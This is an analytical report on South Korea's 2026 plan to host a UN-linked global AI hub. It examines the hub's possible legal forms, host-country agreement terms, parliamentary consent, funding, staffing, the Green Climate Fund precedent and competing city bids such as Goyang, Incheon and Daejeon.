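Officials also continued to describe the hub as a future project. On 7 October Ryu, who had signed the letter in Geneva, told foreign ambassadors at an AI fair in Seoul that South Korea would build a hub linking international organisations, banks, companies and universities, according to *류제명 "한국, 국제기구·은행·산학계 잇는 ‘글로벌 AI 허브’ 구축"* (홍, 2026). On 19 October the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told ministers and vice ministers from about 50 countries that it would launch "soon", according to *배경훈 "글로벌AI 허브 곧 출범"...50개국 앞에서 국제협력 구상 제시* (박, 2026). If the hub had yet to launch in October,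 the "launch" that the ITU and Houngbo welcomed in May was only of an idea. In late November cities were still waiting for the government to invite their bids, as 김 reported.

On 28 May, a week after the ceremony in Seoul, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) opened a smaller project, the AI Governance for Humanity Lab, in Valencia with Spanish support. UN ODET's *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia* (2026) describes the lab as a UN initiative based in that office, and its opening included two days of expert workshops. The lab's city, task and responsible UN body were all settled by then. South Korea's hub, which is far more ambitious, had no settled city or responsible UN body on that date, and only a broad outline of its task.

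Valencia also shows that the UN can support AI centres in several countries at once, as UNDP does by leading the one in Rome while backing South Korea's. No other government is publicly trying to build this particular hub, so "winning" it is a slightly misleading term, and South Korea is unlikely to lose it to a rival. The more realistic risk is that the agencies will stay friendly and attend the ceremonies but send almost no staff.

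South Korea has won public backing from nine organisations for a hub that it designed itself, much more support than it had in February. The claim of victory will not be accurate until at least one of them signs a binding agreement that names the staff it will send, the work they will do and who will pay them.

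## Law, money and site: what hosting the hub requires

To turn the non-binding letter of March 2026 into a working office, South Korea and the agencies have to settle the hub's legal form, sign a host country agreement (the treaty-like contract under which an international body operates in a country), find the money, choose a city and recruit staff. By late November 2026, only the choice of a city was visibly under way.

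The hub's legal form logically comes first, because it determines who signs everything else. Nobody can say how big a campus the hub needs until they know which agencies will send staff.

### Which legal form would suit the hub?

South Korea could ask other states to found a new international organisation by treaty. The organisation would have its own budget, staff and governing body, and could own a data centre. But governments take years to negotiate and ratify such treaties, and the organisation would have no immunity in other countries until they granted it. The Green Climate Fund in Songdo, which is not a UN agency, has had to ask developing countries for immunity one at a time.

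A joint office inside an existing agency would be quicker. The UN International Computing Centre works this way, relying on the WHO's legal status. If the ITU did the same for the hub, it could employ the platform's engineers and sign contracts for all the agencies involved. The other agencies would have to follow the ITU's hiring and purchasing rules, and the ITU might be liable when another agency's tool went wrong.

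The agencies could also open separate offices next to each other, as about ten UN organisations have done in a shared building in Copenhagen. Each would keep its own rules and could move in when it was ready. This is the easiest arrangement legally, but agencies that share a building don't necessarily share software.

South Korea has also used a domestic foundation as a first step towards an international organisation. The Global Green Growth Institute, which advises governments on environmentally friendly growth, began in Seoul in 2010 as a foundation and became a treaty organisation in 2012. A foundation for the hub could open quickly, but until it changed status, South Korean ministries would supervise it and prosecutors could demand its files. The refugee agency would therefore be unwise to keep any records there.

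Separate offices with a small joint technical unit under one agency look like the best fit. The joint unit could build the common platform from the negotiators' two-stage plan, and each agency's office could work on using it. The government has not said publicly which form it prefers.

### The host country agreement, clause by clause

South Korea belongs to two conventions, from 1946 and 1947, that give the UN and its specialised agencies basic immunities in member countries. Together they can cover most of the nine organisations in the May statement. The IOM is an exception because it is a related organisation, and it depends on separate agreements with individual states. A host country agreement covers matters the conventions leave out, such as who pays for the building.

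The agreement normally begins with legal personality, which is the capacity to sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. The hub would need this to rent computers or hire an engineer. But if the hub were a unit of the ITU, the agreement would only have to state that the ITU acts for it.

The clauses on premises bar police and other officials from entering without the organisation's permission, and require the host to protect the building from outside. They also cover rent, repairs and utilities. Electricity is a minor expense for an ordinary office but could be one of the largest for a hub with its own AI chips, so South Korea should say early whether it will pay the bill.

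International organisations' archives are inviolable, so the host may not search or seize them, but this rule was written in the 1940s with paper in mind. If the hub rented space in a commercial data centre, a prosecutor investigating another customer could seize a server that also held health records from Malawi. The agencies' lawyers will therefore want the agreement to cover data on rented machines and to specify what the company must do when the police arrive. Luxembourg set a precedent in 2017, when it agreed to give an Estonian government data centre on its territory protection similar to an embassy's.

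South Korean courts could not normally hear a lawsuit against the hub unless the organisation waived its immunity. A supplier with an unpaid bill would usually go to arbitration instead, and an employee with a grievance would go to an international tribunal. It is much less clear where a patient could bring a claim if a model built at the hub missed her tumour. An agreement with South Korea cannot settle that question for a patient in Malawi, for example, so each joint project would need its own terms on liability.

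Most staff have immunity only for what they do in their jobs, so an engineer who hits a cyclist while driving on a day off has no protection. A few of the most senior officials get the same immunity as diplomats. The organisation is supposed to waive anyone's immunity when immunity would obstruct justice.

Tax clauses exempt the organisation from direct taxes and customs duties, which saves a lot of money for a body that imports expensive chips. They usually exempt staff salaries from income tax too, although some countries don't extend this to their own citizens.

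Visa clauses cover employees, their families and visitors. Permission for spouses to work often matters as much to a recruit as salary. Short courses are harder to cover because participants change every few weeks and many come from countries whose citizens struggle to get visas. A written rule on equal access for all nationalities would belong in these clauses.

South Korean men must also do military service. When the country joined the 1946 convention, it declared that the exemption from national service for UN staff would not apply to its own citizens. A 24-year-old South Korean man working as a programmer at the hub could therefore have to leave for the army.

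Finally, the parties have to settle how much notice either side must give to end the agreement, and who keeps the computers, models and data if the hub closes.

### The National Assembly's consent

The president concludes treaties, but Article 60 of the constitution gives the National Assembly the right to consent to several kinds, including those that concern important international organisations, place a major financial burden on the state, or deal with matters normally governed by statute. A full host country agreement for the hub would probably fall under all three. Once in force, it would have the same effect as domestic law, so it could exempt people from taxes.

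A short agreement that only applied the existing conventions to a new office might not need a vote. This is another advantage of separate agency offices, but it also gives members of parliament a reason to watch what the government leaves out.

The government is unlikely to lose a vote on the agreement, because the Democratic Party, which Kim Min-seok leads, has a majority. The opposition could still ask useful questions about the cost.

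### The Green Climate Fund precedent

The Green Climate Fund pays for projects that help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. According to Breeze in Busan, the fund is the clearest evidence that South Korea can host a major international institution, because the country negotiated a formal headquarters agreement for it and put its own obligations in legal terms.

| Step | Green Climate Fund | The hub, late November 2026 |
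|---|---|---|
| International decision to create it | Governments agreed in December 2010 and adopted its basic rules in December 2011 | A non-binding letter and a joint statement |
| Choice of country | The Fund's board chose South Korea from six candidates on 20 October 2012 | No formal selection known |
| Choice of city | Songdo was part of the bid | Incheon expects a decision around February 2027 |
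| Host country agreement | Signed on 10 June 2013, in force on 27 August 2013 | None announced |
| Opening | 4 December 2013 | The government's aim is 2027 |

The Fund opened its headquarters quickly, about thirteen and a half months after the board's choice. Its negotiators already knew what the Fund was, who governed it and where it would be based, and Incheon had a new office tower nearly ready. The hub's negotiators don't have any of these advantages yet.

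South Korea also offered 15 floors of the tower rent-free, $40 million between 2014 and 2017 to help developing countries build capacity, and about $1 million a year towards running costs until 2019. Like other contributors, it then pledged money for the Fund's projects: $100 million in the first fundraising round, $200 million in the second and $300 million in the third. The increases were voluntary, but a host looks bad if it gives little to an institution it houses, and UN agencies may expect similar growth from the hub's host.

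An opening ceremony is also poor evidence that an institution is working. The Fund approved its first projects in November 2015, almost two years after it opened in Songdo.

### The money known so far

박 reported that the supplementary budget of April 2026 included 500 million won for site selection, which is still the only sum reported for the hub. South Korea's first offer to help developing countries through the Green Climate Fund was roughly a hundred times as large.

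In May, officials were considering including the hub in the 2027 budget proposal. The government would normally have sent that proposal to parliament by early September, and the constitution sets 2 December as the deadline for a vote, so a budget figure for the hub may well exist by now. The November reports on Daejeon's and Incheon's bids do not give one.

The Asia-Pacific AI hub, a special zone that grew out of the 2025 APEC summit, is separate from the attempt to attract the AI work of UN agencies. On 30 July, 박 (2026) reported in *글로벌 이어 '아태 AI 허브'까지…韓, 세계 AI 거점 속도낸다* that the government would begin work on a budget and regulatory changes for the zone in the second half of the year. A 2027 budget line for an "AI hub" could therefore be for that zone and its start-ups rather than for the UN hub.

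An international professional costs a UN agency roughly $200,000 a year, including allowances. If the hub employed fifty, they would cost about $10 million a year, not counting chips or field tests. South Korea can afford this, but the expense is permanent, and the agencies will want to know what happens to the funding when a government with other priorities takes over.

The city chosen to host the hub may provide some of the money. Incheon provided the building for the Green Climate Fund, and the cities now competing for the hub are preparing similar offers.

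### How many staff, and how many of them Korean?

Staffing talks were under way in late May, but no result has been announced. South Korea has good reasons to want a high share of the staff to be Korean. Its taxpayers will probably pay most of the bill, and engineers who had worked alongside the WHO would bring useful experience back to South Korean companies and ministries. But the UN Charter requires recruitment mainly on merit, with attention to geographical spread, and forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. A fixed quota for the host's citizens would be hard to reconcile with both rules, and specialised agencies have similar ones.

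There are easier ways to reach a similar result. UN offices normally hire administrative and support staff locally, so many of the hub's employees would be Korean anyway. South Korea could also pay for young Korean professionals to spend a few years at the agencies, as it and other donors already do, or lend experts for specific projects. Experts on loan need clear contracts, because an engineer who expects to return to a South Korean ministry or company may struggle to judge its products impartially.

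The number of staff the agencies send is the more important of the two. If the WHO sends one liaison officer and South Korea supplies 60 engineers, the hub will in practice be a South Korean institute with a few UN staff, whatever its legal form.

### How the government is choosing the site

Herald Business reported on 16 November that the science ministry, which leads the selection with the National Information Society Agency, plans to choose the site through an open contest among local governments.

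The expected dates have become more precise and perhaps a little later. On 10 August, The Asia Business Daily reported that the government would invite bids in the second half of 2026 and announce a winner between the end of the year and early 2027. By 25 November, Incheon expected the contest to open in December, with proposals due in January and an evaluation around February, according to 김. The ministry could easily choose different dates.

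The articles on the city bids do not mention any official selection criteria, so the cities have had to guess at them. Each has tended to describe the hub as the kind of facility it could most easily host.

#### Goyang's bid

Goyang is a city of about a million people north-west of Seoul, and many of its residents commute to the capital. Its mayor, Min Kyung-sun, wants to change that by hosting an international organisation, which he expects to attract other institutions and companies in a "snowball effect" and make Goyang economically self-sufficient.

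The city began its bid with a meeting of officials, experts and residents on 20 July 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Min Kyungsun's AI Initiative* lists the tasks of a new task force: reviewing locations and living conditions, revising local ordinances, finding partners at home and abroad, and preparing financial support. By 10 August the city had set up the task force in its Smart City Division and was planning a citizens' committee to build public support and an expert panel to advise on strategy.

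Goyang's main asset is KINTEX, the largest exhibition and convention centre in South Korea. The city argues that the hub could open early because it could use the centre's offices and conference rooms immediately, the Asia Business Daily reports. The city also advertises that Incheon International Airport is about 40 minutes away and that Seoul Station is 18 minutes away on the GTX-A express line. It expects to complete a technology park, a broadcasting and media district, a content-industry cluster and a third KINTEX exhibition hall by 2027.

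KINTEX is a strong choice if the government wants to open the hub in 2027, because almost any new building would take longer. It is less suitable for the ten years after that, because an exhibition centre is built for conferences, which Geneva already hosts, and the agencies would also need quiet offices, secure computers and places to test their tools.

The city also has a theme, "AI for Peace", based on its closeness to the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, and it wants to teach international AI law with the Judicial Research and Training Institute. The peace theme is distinctive, but none of the organisations in the May statement is a peacekeeping body. They mostly work on health, jobs, food, children, migration and development. The law courses would suit a hub that sets international regulations and standards, which is mainly how Goyang describes it, but they will matter less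 if South Korea keeps its promise to concentrate on applied work.

Goyang also cites a 2024 BBC article that included it among five sustainable cities, which is pleasant but unlikely to decide anything.

A citizens' campaign had collected 69,435 signatures for the hub by 17 November, according to 박 (2026), in *‘글로벌 AI 허브’ 고양 유치 ‘10만 시민 서명운동’ 목표 달성 눈앞*. The target is 100,000, so the headline was a little early in saying the goal was within reach. The signatures show the ministry that residents would welcome the hub, but they are little evidence of whether ITU engineers would want to live in Goyang. They will also make it hard for the mayor to withdraw the money later.

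#### The other candidates

Incheon has the most obvious case because it has brought 15 international organisations to Songdo since 2006, when a UN training centre for information technology arrived. On 23 July the mayor told their representatives that few cities in the world had so many international organisations within walking distance of each other, Asia Business Daily reported. New staff would find colleagues who had already worked out schools, banks and visas. The city planned to launch a council of companies, universities and public bodies on 16 December to support its bid. The council's four groups held preliminary meetings in November, according to 김.

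Daejeon, in the centre of the country, bases its bid on research. On 16 November it signed an agreement with 36 institutions, including the science university KAIST and national institutes for electronics, energy and measurement. Mayor Heo Tae-jeong presented the city as a place to verify AI solutions, Herald Business reported. The institutes would support work on policy and standards, companies would help with field tests, and universities would train people. This matches the hub's stated functions better than most bids do. Daejeon is also next to Sejong, home of the science ministry, but it is much further from the main international airport than Incheon or Goyang.

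The detailed proposal for Gwangju, in the south-west, comes from the Gwangju Institute, a local think tank, and is not a city bid. Asia Business Daily's *Gwangju Should Leap Forward as a Hub for International Cooperation*, from May 2026, describes a national AI data centre with more than 2,500 advanced AI chips and a city identity built on democracy and human rights. The institute suggested attracting an Asia-Pacific office of the UN International Computing Centre. This is sensible because it would make the hub's most awkward potential competitor a tenant. The institute was also frank about what Gwangju lacked, calling for legal changes, land and operating support, international schools, health care and housing for foreigners, and a return to normal operations at Muan airport.

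Osan, a city south of Seoul, made an early bid on 15 April, proposing its planned Segyo 3 new town as the site and citing nearby semiconductor companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Osan City Pursues ‘Global AI Hub’ in Segyo 3 New City*. The announcement came seven weeks before local elections. The city seems to have understood the project only loosely, since it credited the ITU, which deals with telecommunications, with research on reducing defects in semiconductor production. It is unclear whether Osan still intends to compete.

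Incheon would be the favourite if the government considered only the needs of foreign staff, but it may also consider regional balance. South Korean politicians have long complained that jobs and institutions are concentrated around Seoul, and Incheon, Goyang and Osan are all in the capital region. Putting the hub in Daejeon or Gwangju would answer that complaint but might make recruitment harder, since officials had already found that many Western staff preferred to stay in the West. The ministry could split the functions between cities, with offices in Songdo and testing in Daejeon, for example. That would satisfy more local governments but weaken the argument for bringing people together.

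The agencies' role in the choice is also unclear. The cities are making their case to the ministry, and so far only Incheon is known to have consulted international organisations as a group. Before it announces a winner, the government would be wise to show the shortlist to the agencies that might send staff.

### Can the hub open in 2027?

In late May, the government aimed to open the hub in 2027, and Asia Business Daily reported that the task force had begun "final preparations". Half a year later, the host country agreement, legal form, staffing and long-term budget were still not public, and the contest between cities had apparently not opened.

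If the government chooses a city in February 2027 and then moves as fast as it did with the Green Climate Fund, the hub will open in the spring of 2028. The government could save time by negotiating with the agencies before it chooses a city, since the clauses on immunity and tax are the same for Incheon and Daejeon. It may already be doing so privately. But the talks could take longer than they did for the Fund, which was one organisation with one board, because South Korea may now have to satisfy nine separate legal teams.

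The hub could therefore still open on a small scale in 2027. One or two agencies could send a few people under the existing conventions, borrow rooms in KINTEX or Songdo and start a project with money from the science ministry. A permanent campus with staff from most of the nine organisations will almost certainly take longer.
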